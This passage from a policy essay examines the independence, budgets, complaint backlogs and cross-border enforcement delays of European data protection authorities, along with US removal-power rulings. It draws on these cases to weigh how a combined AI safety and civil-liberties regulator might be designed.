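Regulators can also be influenced by the jobs they hope to get after they leave office. Helen Dixon led the DPC from 2014 to 2024 and then served as a communications regulator until February 2025 (Irish Legal News' *Former data protection commissioner Helen Dixon joins Mason Hayes & Curran*). In March 2026 she became a consultant at the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, where she advises clients on digital regulation.

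The firm has acted for Meta in "significant international data transfer proceedings", according to Legal 500's *Mason Hayes & Curran Professional Services Ltd*. The DPC's largest fine under Dixon, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was also over data transfers. The firm's work on those proceedings shows that Meta has been an important client, but it doesn't show that the firm is Meta's main law firm, as some accounts of Dixon's move say.

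Dixon did not go to work for Meta, and she will not advise on any matter she helped decide as a regulator, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Introducing Helen Dixon as Global Digital Regulatory Consultant*. She had also left the DPC two years earlier. The size of the Meta fine makes it hard to argue that she was soft on the company in the hope of a job. Her move is still a fair example of a gap in the guarantee, because Article 54 leaves each country to decide what commissioners may do after their term. Her successors can see that technology companies' lawyers will pay for their experience.

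In November 2026 UN experts said that independent data protection authorities were essential to the right to privacy, particularly where powerful technology companies are involved (Irish Legal News' *UN experts*). According to Ryan (2026), the experts are in contact with the Irish government about its supervision of those companies.

### The delayed choice of an EDPS

The EU has had trouble appointing its European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The European Parliament and the member states' governments jointly choose the EDPS from a list that the Commission draws up, although the EDPS supervises all of these institutions. Wojciech Wiewiórowski's term ended in December 2024. A committee of the Parliament preferred Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official, while the governments preferred to keep Wiewiórowski, and neither side gave way.

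Several people complained to the Commission about the process for appointing the European Data Protection Supervisor and received no answer. In August 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU's institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's failure to reply (Kroet, 2025, *Ombudsman opens inquiry into Commission’s silence on EU privacy chief*). The inquiry does not cover the appointment process itself (Agence Europe, *European Ombudsman opens inquiry into process of appointing European Data Protection Supervisor*).

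Wiewiórowski was still in office on 20 April 2026, sixteen months after his term ended, when he met Meta's representatives in Venice to discuss data protection and AI. The EDPS's *Minutes of the meeting with Meta on 20 April 2026* (2026) list him as Supervisor but do not record whether he had a new mandate. EU law keeps a Supervisor in office until a successor takes over.

The delay did put him in an awkward position. In March 2024 he had found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law. In July 2025, while still a candidate for another term, he closed the case because the Commission had made changes. He may have been entirely right to do so, but he was judging an institution that had a part in the selection, and the court's reasoning about prior compliance warns against that kind of situation. A single long, non-renewable term would avoid it, and so would a deadline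 after which somebody else makes the choice.

### Removal at will in the United States

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members. One Republican remained, so the board could not start new oversight projects or issue formal reports. Two of the former members sued and won in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended that ruling within weeks. Congress had never explicitly limited the president's power to remove board members.

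The president stopped the board's work without repealing any law, by dismissing three members and leaving it without a quorum. If a combined AI regulator had a similar quorum rule, a president who disliked its findings on surveillance could halt its safety inspections in the same way. If the two jobs belonged to separate bodies, dismissing the members of one would at least not stop the other's work.

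An explicit limit on dismissals would no longer help much. By law, a president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to the dismissal letter quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the president's power to dismiss her and overruled a 1935 precedent.

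The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or takes them to court. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but removal protections at dozens of other commissions are now in doubt. On the same day, the court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sotomayor asked in her dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

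A federal AI regulator that could order a company to halt a model would clearly use executive power, and a new agency would have no historical tradition to support its independence, so the president could almost certainly fire its leaders at will. That changes little for the Sanders–Casar bill or Anthropic's draft, since both already rely on departments under the president. It matters a great deal for anyone who hopes an independent body will monitor users. Congress should assume that if it lets a federal regulator read people's conversations with a chatbot, it is giving that power to whoever is president.

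The Congressional Research Service sets out some options that Congress still has. Congress could require a quorum, or more than a bare majority for a decision, so that the president's party could not act alone. Neither suits an AI regulator well. A president can use a quorum rule to close a body, as the oversight board shows, and a commission that needs votes from both parties may not manage to halt a dangerous model within hours.

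Another possibility is an auditor who answers to Congress, like the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office and whom the president cannot dismiss. Such an auditor could examine how an AI agency treats people and publish the results, but could not enforce anything, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. A federal AI watchdog can therefore be independent of the president or have power over companies, but probably not both. States have more freedom because the ruling is about the president, not governors.

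### The case for more political control

Germany lost its case in 2010, but its argument is stronger for AI than it was for privacy. SCL's *The Independence Illusion* defends the German position by comparing the authorities with judges, who are independent. If a judge danced naked in the courtroom or slept through the closing arguments, someone, probably the state, would still have to intervene. On this view, reviewing whether a regulator acts rationally, lawfully and proportionately is a normal part of democracy. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had also sided with Germany.

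The court answered that a regulator can be independent of ministers and still be under democratic control. Parliament can appoint its leaders, define its powers by law and require it to report, and courts can overturn its decisions. That is a good answer for a privacy authority, whose worst mistake may make a company lose a product or pay a large fine. A body that could halt the most advanced AI models might deprive a country of much of its economic growth or its lead over a military rival, and voters could not remove the people responsible. It would also have to judge how much danger is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make that judgment because it is largely political.

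Governments also know things that a regulator may not, such as how close another country is to building the same model. But they are not neutral about AI, because they buy it for their armed forces and police and want the investment it brings. The US administration's unannounced withdrawals of models show how political control can go wrong when nobody has to give reasons.

The Bank of England's arrangement with the government is a possible compromise. The government sets the inflation target and the Bank sets interest rates itself. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury may give the Bank orders on rates, but these lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. The Treasury has never used this power. For AI, Parliament could decide what level of risk is acceptable and the regulator could apply that standard to each model. Ministers could overrule the regulator's decision to halt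 a model only in public and with Parliament's approval.

Such an override would work for safety but not for civil liberties. When the regulator finds that the police have misused face recognition, an override would let the government dismiss a finding against itself. A combined regulator would therefore need two levels of independence, with ministers able to overrule its decisions on safety but barred from intervening in those on civil liberties. Because the same leaders would be in charge of both, they would have a reason to go easy on the police so that ministers left their safety decisions alone. The Court of Justice would recognise that as prior compliance.

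## Money, staff and the weight of complaints

A government can leave its regulator short of money even if it never gives it orders, and the law then largely determines which work suffers. People can sue a data protection authority for ignoring their complaints, but not for failing to open an inspection. The head of an understaffed authority will therefore assign staff to complaints and postpone inspections. That is reasonable in any one year, but if it happens every year, the authority ends up investigating only what people happen to complain about.

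### What the authorities' staff say

FRA conducted its interviews between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities it spoke separately to the head, an official who worked on cooperation, and one who handled complaints, investigations or penalties. Interviewees from only six of the 27 member states thought their authority had enough staff for its compulsory tasks. In their returns to the EDPB for 2023, 20 authorities said they had too little money and 23 said they had too few people.

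Many interviewees said that their authority put complaints first and, as a result, neglected advice to legislators, information for the public and companies, and own-initiative investigations. Two authorities could afford to investigate only in the capital city. One official wanted to do more preventive work so that fewer complaints would arrive, and told FRA, "We are dealing with trees, instead of the forest." Another said that most of the authority's cases were disputes between private individuals, although the GDPR was designed for large organisations. Even though they put complaints first, two authorities could not deal with all of them.

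More money had not ended the shortages. The European Commission's first review of the GDPR, in 2020, found that the authorities' combined staff had grown by 42% and their budgets by 49%. But the GDPR had also increased their work, and later EU laws added duties, often without funds. FRA, which had reported shortages in 2010 and 2014, found them again.

A larger budget only partly solves the problem of recruitment. In at least eight authorities, IT specialists tended to leave for private companies once the authority had trained them. National pay rules stopped some authorities from matching private salaries, and general civil service competitions brought in generalists. One authority had only two IT experts. An AI regulator would have to compete with AI laboratories for model testers, so it would need freedom from civil service pay scales as well as a larger budget.

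FRA did not check what the officials said, and a public body's staff have an interest in saying that it needs more money. The complaints are more credible, though, because legal officers in two authorities said they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. If the shortage were only a claim made to get more money, the managers should have been the ones insisting on it. The disagreement may also mean that some shortages come from how managers distribute staff.

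### Complaints written with AI

Since those interviews, AI has made complaining much easier. According to the EDPB (2026), the authorities reported at a meeting in Dublin in July 2026 that complaints had risen considerably in number and complexity, partly because of AI. The increase put "additional strain on already stretched resources" and limited what every authority could do.

People use chatbots to draft complaints. This helps those who could not have written a clear letter themselves, and some of them will have been wronged. But Ireland's DPC warns that these complaints are often inaccurate or invalid, and they arrive with more paperwork. Writing a long complaint now takes a few minutes, but an official still has to read it, ask the company for its side and reply. An authority can use AI to sort and summarise complaints, which should save some of that time.

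### Ireland's growing backlog

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It concluded 11,734, an increase of 12%. New cases exceeded concluded cases by 4,426, compared with 581 in 2024.

A simple projection shows how long the DPC might take to catch up. Suppose new cases stay at the 2025 level and the DPC concludes 12% more cases each year.

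| Year | New cases | Cases concluded | Change in backlog | Total added since the start of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 (actual) | 16,160 | 11,734 | +4,426 | 4,426 |
| 2026 | 16,160 | 13,142 | +3,018 | 7,444 |
| 2027 | 16,160 | 14,719 | +1,441 | 8,885 |
| 2028 | 16,160 | 16,485 | −325 | 8,560 |

The backlog would grow by about 8,900 cases over three years and begin to shrink only in 2028. At the same rate, the DPC would not clear the extra cases until 2031.

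Both assumptions are probably too optimistic. In the first months of 2026, contacts were 60% above their 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). If new cases stayed at that level, about 17,700 a year, the backlog would grow by some 13,300 cases before starting to shrink in 2029. Output may not keep rising by 12% a year either. The DPC achieved that increase in 2025 with nearly 18% more staff, up from 251 to 295, while its state funding rose by less than 4%, or about €1 million, to €29.12 million. New recruits should become more productive with experience, but the DPC cannot keep hiring at that pace without a much larger budget.

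The backlog is less alarming than it sounds, because a "case" can be a request for advice. Only 3,385 of the 16,160 cases went on to the complaints procedure. The DPC concluded 2,569 complaints during the year. Of these, 1,691 dated from earlier years and 878 were new, so it concluded about a quarter of the new complaints by the end of December.

Many of these complaints are also about something other than privacy. The largest group, 42%, concerned people's requests to see the data an organisation held on them. The DPC says most of these had another cause, such as a soured relationship with an employer, an argument about money or poor customer service. People have a right to their data whatever their motive, but an authority that follows its complaints will spend much of its time on employment disputes, which are a poor guide to where personal data is most at risk.

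Ireland's record also shows that a large number of complaints does not always stop an authority from doing work it chooses for itself. While the queue grew, the DPC completed four large inquiries. One of them, which it had opened itself, concerned TikTok's transfers of Europeans' data to China and led to fines of €530 million, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026). That was nearly all of the €530.8 million it imposed in 2025.

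A likely reason is how the DPC divides its staff. It has three teams for large inquiries and investigations, each with its own head, and a separate unit for national complaints. When complaints rise, the queue gets longer, but the DPC does not automatically move investigators to shorten it. Many smaller authorities have too few staff to divide this way. FRA found that smaller and newer authorities generally suffered most from shortages.

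### Do 99.93% of complaints end without a decision?

The best-known criticism of the DPC is that it hardly ever decides a complaint. In April 2021 noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy cases, calculated that at least 99.93% of complaints see no decision. In *Irish DPC "handles" 99,93% of GDPR complaints, without decision?* (2021), noyb compared the more than 10,000 complaints the DPC had reported for 2020 with the six or seven formal decisions it planned for 2021. Seven out of 10,000 is 0.07%, which leaves 99.93%.

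That calculation compares one year's complaints with the next year's planned decisions. It also overstates the number of complaints, because the 10,151 that Helen Dixon, then head of the DPC, reported to parliament for 2020 were "individual cases", a broader category (Dixon (2021), in *5-Minute Opening Statement*). noyb's founder, Max Schrems, had given the same committee better numbers for 2020, 4,660 complaints and 10 decisions (Schrems (2021), in *Written submission in relation to the "General Data Protection Regulation"*). On those numbers, about 99.8% of complaints led to no decision. The correction hardly changes noyb's point, although the figure is now more than five years old.

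Dixon did not dispute that decisions were rare, but said the law did not require them. She told the committee that the DPC had to try to settle each complaint amicably and, if that failed, produce an outcome, "which may not be a decision". She also said that the DPC had concluded 60% of the complaints lodged in 2020 within the year.

In *Responding to Data Protection Commissioner’s remarks at the Justice Committee Hearing*, Ryan (2021) replied for the ICCL that the GDPR obliges an authority to investigate every complaint and tell the person the outcome. He accepted an exception only for complaints that the person withdraws, and Irish law treats a successful settlement as a withdrawal. His position and Dixon's are closer than they sound, since Article 57 uses the word "outcome" and lets the authority investigate "to the extent appropriate". Dixon's reading is weaker for cross-border complaints.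 The ICCL (2022) argues that Irish law requires a draft decision on each of these, but the DPC reported settling 86% of them.

Many people are better off with a settlement. Someone who wants a copy of their personnel file gets it sooner, and one official told FRA that a single phone call often resolved a complaint. But authorities disagree about the practice. Half of the member states had never settled a complaint this way, while Ireland, Luxembourg, Hungary and Austria had each done so several hundred times.

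A settlement has two drawbacks for everyone else. The company may change its behaviour only towards the person who complained, and there is no ruling that others can rely on or challenge. The campaign group Ekō raised the second problem when it objected to the DPC's handling of a complaint about Meta's direct marketing. Ekō argued that if the DPC thought the complaint had no merit, the DPC should say so in a decision that could be contested (Ekō's *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*). The first drawback would matter more with AI, because a company could apologise to each person its model had treated unfairly without changing the model.

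An authority that issues few decisions or fines relative to its caseload can still be strict with large companies. Across the EU, 1.3% of cases end in a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day*. Decision Marketing's *Revealed* gives rates for 2018 to 2023 that range from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, with Ireland at 0.26% and France at 0.10%. Despite Ireland's low rate, its DPC had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025. The rate mainly measures what an individual complainant can expect, which is very little in most countries.

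Money doesn't explain the whole Irish record either. In 2019 the Irish and Spanish authorities had similar budgets, of about €15.2 million and €14.2 million. By early 2021 Schrems knew of eleven Irish decisions under the GDPR, eight of them against public bodies, while the Spanish authority listed 650 decisions. Ireland's cases against the largest technology companies are harder than most of Spain's. But Schrems also blamed an Irish procedure of six to twelve steps, some of them repetitive, and Dixon told the committee that the DPC had not spent its full budget. A well-funded AI regulator with a similar procedure could still be slow.

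### State budgets and fees

The Irish state funds the DPC and receives the fines it imposes once a court has confirmed them. The 2025 fines were about 18 times the DPC's funding for the year, but the DPC cannot keep any of them. This rule is sensible because a regulator funded by its fines would have a reason to pursue the richest companies, whether or not they were the worst offenders.

In most EU countries, the authority must send its budget request to the justice ministry or another ministry for approval, although it also supervises those ministries. Officials in two countries told FRA that the annual budget took about two years to arrive. In four others, finance officials refused an increase, saying the authority's functions had not changed. FRA recommends giving the authority its own line in the state budget, so that parliament and the public can at least see any cut.

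Most organisations that use personal data in Britain must pay the country's data protection authority an annual fee, which since February 2025 has been £52, £78 or £3,763, depending mainly on their size. The fees pay for the authority's data protection work. Because so many organisations contribute and even the highest fee is small, the authority does not depend on any one of them. Ministers still have some control because they set the fees by regulation. Fee income also depends on the number of organisations paying, so it does not rise when each of them attracts more complaints.

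That funding model would be hard to apply to the safety half of an AI regulator, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If five of them split a €100 million budget equally and one stopped developing models, the regulator would lose €20 million, a fifth of its income. A fee based on revenue would be worse in one respect, because the regulator would cut its own budget by halting a profitable model.

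Companies that pay large fees also have a reason to contest them. The EU charges very large online platforms for their supervision under its Digital Services Act, and Meta and TikTok went to court over the amount. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees, because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

It is still fair to make developers pay for testing their models, since they profit from the models while taxpayers carry much of the risk. The safest arrangement would be for the state to collect the levy and guarantee the regulator a fixed sum for several years, whatever the levy brings in. Companies could then contest their bills without affecting inspections, and the regulator would lose no income if a model were halted.

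### What would be left for safety testing

Suppose a combined regulator has 300 staff, about as many as the DPC, with 200 handling complaints and 100 testing models. If complaints rise by 45% in a year and each takes as long as before, the regulator needs 290 people to handle them, which leaves 10 for testing. If it hired as fast as the DPC did in 2025, it would have about 63 people for testing.

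The regulator would lose model testers to complaint handling gradually, through vacancies. No sensible manager would reassign all 90 testers at once, and few would stay if one tried. But whenever a tester left for a laboratory, the regulator would have to choose between trying to fill a difficult post and hiring someone to answer complainants, who have a legal right to a reply. After a few years, the testing team could be half its original size without anybody having decided to shrink it. The data protection authorities' neglected inspections suggest that a shared budget would have this effect.

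The main objection is that governments care more about AI safety than they ever did about privacy, and will fund it. This objection has some merit. In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million, more than three times the DPC's funding for 2025. Officials told FRA that finance ministries tend to see data protection as hindering innovation and bringing in no revenue, and one said that people regarded privacy as a luxury. A body that could also promise to prevent a catastrophe could make a better case to finance ministers.

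But the British institute handles no complaints from the public. Its funding shows that safety testing can attract money when it has its own budget, but is weak evidence of how much it would keep if it shared a budget with complaint handling. Political interest also varies a great deal. The American equivalent received up to $10 million for 2024. A government that lost interest in safety could leave the total budget unchanged and let complaint handling use up the testers' share, which would attract less criticism than an open cut.

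If the objection is right, there is the opposite problem. A regulator that received most of its money because ministers feared a catastrophe would want to show them progress on preventing one. It could meet its duty to complainants with little effort, through standard letters and quick settlements, while its best people worked on dangerous models. People whom an algorithm had refused a loan or wrongly matched to a suspect would then lose out.

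Separate budgets for safety and rights would protect whichever was out of favour. Parliament could vote a sum for each and let the regulator move money between them only if it published the amount and the reason. The regulator would lose some flexibility, which could matter in an emergency, so the rule might allow it to transfer staff for a few months. The complaints budget should rise with the number of complaints. Otherwise the regulator would protect its testers only by making complainants wait longer, as the DPC has done to protect its investigators.

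The size of the first budget matters too. The EDPB had only €8.8 million and 47 staff in 2025. Isabelle Vereecken, who heads its secretariat, says in the EDPB's *Clarity in action* that her advice to herself in 2018, when it began, would be to "start bigger, in particular with staff budget requests". She had been cautious at first, and by 2025 there were no longer enough staff for the work.

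## Enforcement across borders

Part of the EDPB's growing workload comes from cases that cross borders. The one-stop-shop procedure for these cases has led to very large fines, but big cases have taken about three to seven years to decide. Italy's data protection authority, acting alone, has restricted AI chatbots within days. A regulator that had to prevent catastrophes would need that speed far more often than a data protection authority does.

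### The one-stop-shop, step by step

The GDPR's one-stop-shop puts one lead authority in charge, normally in the country where the company has its central administration or decides how to use personal data. Without it, a company could face some thirty investigations of the same product and thirty different orders. A disputed case goes through seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Time limit in the GDPR | How it can stall |
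| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Lead authority | The authorities agree which of them leads | None | They disagree, or the company moves its headquarters |
| 2. Investigation | The lead authority gathers evidence and hears the company | None | It has too few staff or puts other cases first |
| 3. Draft decision | The lead authority sends a draft to the others | "Without delay" | The company goes to court over an early draft |
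| 4. Objections | The others may object, and the lead authority revises its draft or refers the dispute | 4 weeks to object, then 2 weeks for a revised draft | The lead authority negotiates for months before doing either |
| 5. Binding decision | The EDPB settles the dispute under Article 65 | 1 month, or 2 in complex cases, plus 2 weeks if there is no two-thirds majority | The file is incomplete, so the clock does not start |
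| 6. Final decision | The lead authority adopts a decision that follows the EDPB's | 1 month | The lead authority sues the EDPB |
| 7. Appeal | The company challenges the result in court | None for the judgment | Several courts hear parts of the same dispute |

The fixed limits add up to about five months. None of them covers the investigation, which is often the longest step.

Cross-border enforcement depends heavily on Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It has received 2,189 cross-border complaints since May 2018 and is the lead authority for 1,927 of them. In two thirds of those, the person complained to another country's authority, which passed the case to Dublin. A backlog in Dublin therefore delays complaints from people across Europe.

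A company can go to court before a regulator's decision is final. In 2018, a user asked Meta for data that its automatic download tools left out, and Meta refused. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) issued a preliminary draft decision on the refusal in October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in the Irish High Court two months later.

### The WhatsApp case

WhatsApp reads the phone numbers in its users' address books, including those of people who have never joined. After users and non-users complained, the DPC opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The DPC sent a draft to the other authorities in December 2020, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *GDPR* (2026). The draft proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million.

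Several authorities objected, and the DPC could not resolve the dispute with them, so it referred the matter to the EDPB. In July 2021 the EDPB told the DPC to find additional breaches and raise the fine (Pingen 2026, *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*). The DPC also had to accept that non-users' phone numbers were still personal data after WhatsApp converted them into codes by "lossy hashing", a method in which several numbers can share one code. In August 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range.

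By then the inquiry had taken two years and eight months. Investigating and drafting took two years, while disagreement between countries added only about eight months and produced a much tougher decision.

The lawsuits have taken longer than the inquiry. WhatsApp challenged the fine in Ireland and the EDPB's decision in the EU's General Court. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case, reasoning that the EDPB's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could contest the final one in Ireland. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling on 10 February 2026 (case C-97/23 P). It held that the EDPB's decision directly changed WhatsApp's legal position because it settled the disputed points for good and left the DPC no discretion.

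It took four and a half years after the fine to establish that an EU court could hear the challenge. The case then went back to the General Court, which must decide, about eight years after the inquiry began, whether WhatsApp broke the rules.

The Court of Justice was right in principle, because a company should be able to challenge the body that in effect decided its case, and an Irish judge is poorly placed to overrule a European board. But companies can now pursue two lawsuits over one fine. The EDPB's annual report for 2025 lists seven other company challenges to its binding decisions that were still open, six from Meta's companies and one from TikTok.

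### The DPC's lawsuit against the EDPB

In December 2022 the EDPB told the DPC to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used specially protected data, such as data about health or political opinions. The DPC sued, arguing that the EDPB could settle disputes about a draft decision but not order an investigation of additional issues.

The General Court dismissed the DPC's case on 29 January 2025. It held that other authorities may object to the scope of an investigation as well as its findings, and that the EDPB may then tell the lead authority to widen the investigation.

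The DPC had a serious point about independence and money. If other authorities can order it to investigate, they can commit Irish staff to work that Ireland pays for and the DPC did not choose. The court's answer is still better, because a lead authority that alone decided what to investigate could keep a company out of trouble without making a finding that anyone could dispute.

More than two years passed between the instruction and the ruling. A similar delay could be dangerous in AI safety. Suppose a lead authority had tested a model for discrimination, but its counterparts suspected the model could also help someone make a weapon. The counterparts couldn't safely wait two years to learn whether they could insist on a test for that risk.

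### What the authorities closed in 2025

Authorities registered 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 the year before, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. They started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, up from 982, and 572 of these were final decisions. One case can involve several procedures, so these figures do not show what share of cases authorities finish.

The EDPB made no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year running. It sees this as progress in building consensus, and some evidence supports that view. When another authority objected to an Irish draft decision about a suspended Microsoft account, the DPC revised the draft and all the authorities accepted it.

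Another reason for the calm may be that many cases end without anything to dispute. The DPC closed 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, in addition to the much larger number of purely Irish ones:

- It settled 163 amicably, or 78%.
- It issued decisions on six. Four ended in reprimands, one of them with an order to change company policies, and in two the DPC found no breach. None led to a fine.
- Its annual report does not break down the other 39. The DPC separately counts 34 cross-border cases that it rejected or dismissed, which may account for most of them.

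Settling a complaint can also take a long time. Someone complained about Google to Hamburg's authority in June 2024, and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) recorded the settlement almost fourteen months later in its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025). The EDPB published this record as a numbered decision, so the 572 final decisions probably include many settlements. Ireland's 163 would be more than a quarter of the total.

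Johnny Ryan of the ICCL told Ekō that the authorities had themselves agreed not to settle cases that affect people everywhere in Europe.

### Has Ireland ever finished an inquiry into Google?

Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that on 21 September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over its use of location data and gave it six months to comply with the law. Critics have often said that the DPC has never finished an inquiry into Google, but that is now out of date.

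The complaints behind the Google location data case date back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). They came from consumer groups in several countries, and the Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry in February 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2020). It circulated a draft decision in October 2023. By January 2024 the draft had drawn four objections, including one about the size of the fine (LexisNexis' *Irish DPC's draft GDPR decision on Google location data* (2024)).

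The final decision came almost three years after the draft. In the WhatsApp case, which went to the EDPB, the same stage took eight months. The EDPB made no binding decision in 2024 or 2025, so the Google dispute went at least two years without a ruling from it. The DPC may have had other reasons for the delay, but the record suggests that seeking consensus can be slower than asking for a ruling.

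The DPC did keep to its timetable for this inquiry. In April 2026 one of its commissioners said the inquiry should finish by the end of the year (MLex's *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says*), and it finished three months early.

The DPC's inquiry into Google's advertising is a better example for the critics. Ryan complained in 2018 about real-time bidding, in which advertisers use personal data to bid, while a page loads, for the chance to show someone an ad. In its *Statement on High Court decision on DPC failure to investigate* (2023), the ICCL called this "the biggest data breach in history" and objected that the DPC had deferred the investigation for five years. The Irish courts accepted that the DPC could complete its inquiry first, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Ryan's case in June 2024 (The Irish Times' *Court dismisses claim data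 watchdog failed to investigate alleged breach by Google* (2024)).

In November 2025, Dale Sunderland, a commissioner at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), said preliminary conclusions in its Google advertising inquiry should come in the first quarter of 2026 (Newman, 2025, *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says*). On 1 April 2026, Newman (2026) reported that the inquiry was still among the "legacy" cases the DPC wanted to wrap up. In September 2024, the DPC had opened another inquiry into Google, about how it developed an AI model (Fortune, 2024).

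Ireland therefore does finish such cases, but it takes six or seven years. The company behind the dating app Tinder waited even longer than Google. The inquiry into it began in January 2020, and the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine on 13 November 2026.

By the time such a decision arrives, the product has usually changed. Google's location fine concerned conduct between May 2018 and February 2020, and the company said it had since revised those policies. OpenAI released GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in June 2020. If the DPC had opened an inquiry into GPT-3 that month and worked at the same pace, it would reach a decision in January 2027.

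### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU has tried to fix the delays with Regulation 2025/2518, which applies to cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* sets out the main changes. Once the authorities confirm which of them leads, that authority has 15 months to produce a draft decision, or another 12 months on top if the case is exceptionally complex. A simpler procedure with a 12-month limit covers cases that earlier decisions have largely answered, unless another authority objects to using it.

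The WhatsApp draft took 24 months, which would have missed the deadline for an ordinary case but met the extended deadline for an exceptionally complex one. The Google location draft took 44 months and would have missed even the extended deadline by almost a year and a half.

An authority that misses a deadline does not lose its case, because a late step remains valid. This is sensible because otherwise a company could escape punishment by dragging out the inquiry. But it leaves complainants to pressure the authority. The European Parliament wanted people to be able to sue a lead authority for missing a deadline. According to the Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*, the final compromise requires courts to consider delays when somebody sues an authority for failing to handle a complaint. Complaints must also end in a decision that people can contest.

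The regulation also creates an early resolution procedure for complaints about individual rights, such as a company's refusal to delete someone's data. If the authority has evidence that the company has put the problem right, it can declare that the complaint no longer has a purpose. The complainant then has four weeks to object. The authority reaches this conclusion itself, whereas in an Irish amicable settlement it helps to arrange an agreement. Even if the authority that received the complaint closes it this way, the lead authority can still investigate the company.

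These changes should help most people who complain after April 2027. They will not help with older cases, including the 53 cross-border inquiries that the DPC still had open at the end of 2025. A 15-month deadline is also of little use against a dangerous AI model, which can be obsolete or widely copied before the deadline passes.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, ten days after ChatGPT users' chat titles leaked, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. The authority's president signed the order alone under an emergency rule, and it would have lapsed if the board had not ratified it within 30 days.

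OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. In April the authority listed what the company had to do to return, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began. By then it had explained more clearly how it used personal data, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. The order did not stop the leak, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug. Some Italians got around the block with software that hides a user's location.

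In this case the temporary order achieved far more than the fine. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT three years before the annulment, while it was trying to get back into the Italian market.

An order works much better against a company that wants to stay in the market. The companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, were less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Italian authority asked them what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly keep using it, and anyone could still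 download DeepSeek's open-weight models.

Italy could act so quickly because neither company had an establishment in the EU at the time, so the one-stop-shop did not apply. OpenAI has since made its Dublin company responsible for European users' data, and Italy sent its file on ChatGPT to the DPC.

A national authority can use Article 66 of the GDPR against a company whose lead authority is in another country. In exceptional circumstances, it can impose urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent decision, which is due within two weeks of receiving a complete file. Norway's authority used Article 66 in July 2023 to temporarily ban Meta from some kinds of targeted advertising. The EDPB extended the ban to the rest of the European Economic Area in late October, more than three months later. That is slow for an emergency procedure, although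 one-stop-shop cases usually take longer.

The lead authority can also go to court. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, though it had been using the posts for about three months.

### Which route suits a danger that unfolds in days?

| Case | Start | First order or fine | Time taken | Where it applied |
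| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tinder | Inquiry, January 2020 | November 2026 | 6 years 10 months | Across the EU |
| Google location data | Inquiry, February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months | Across the EU |
| TikTok transfers to China | Inquiry, September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months | Across the EU |
| WhatsApp | Inquiry, December 2018 | August 2021 | 2 years 8 months | Across the EU |
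| ChatGPT | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 days | Italy |
| DeepSeek | Questions to the companies, 28 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 2 days | Italy |

Only an emergency order is fast enough for a danger that unfolds in days. The one-stop-shop procedure can decide on penalties and permanent rules later.

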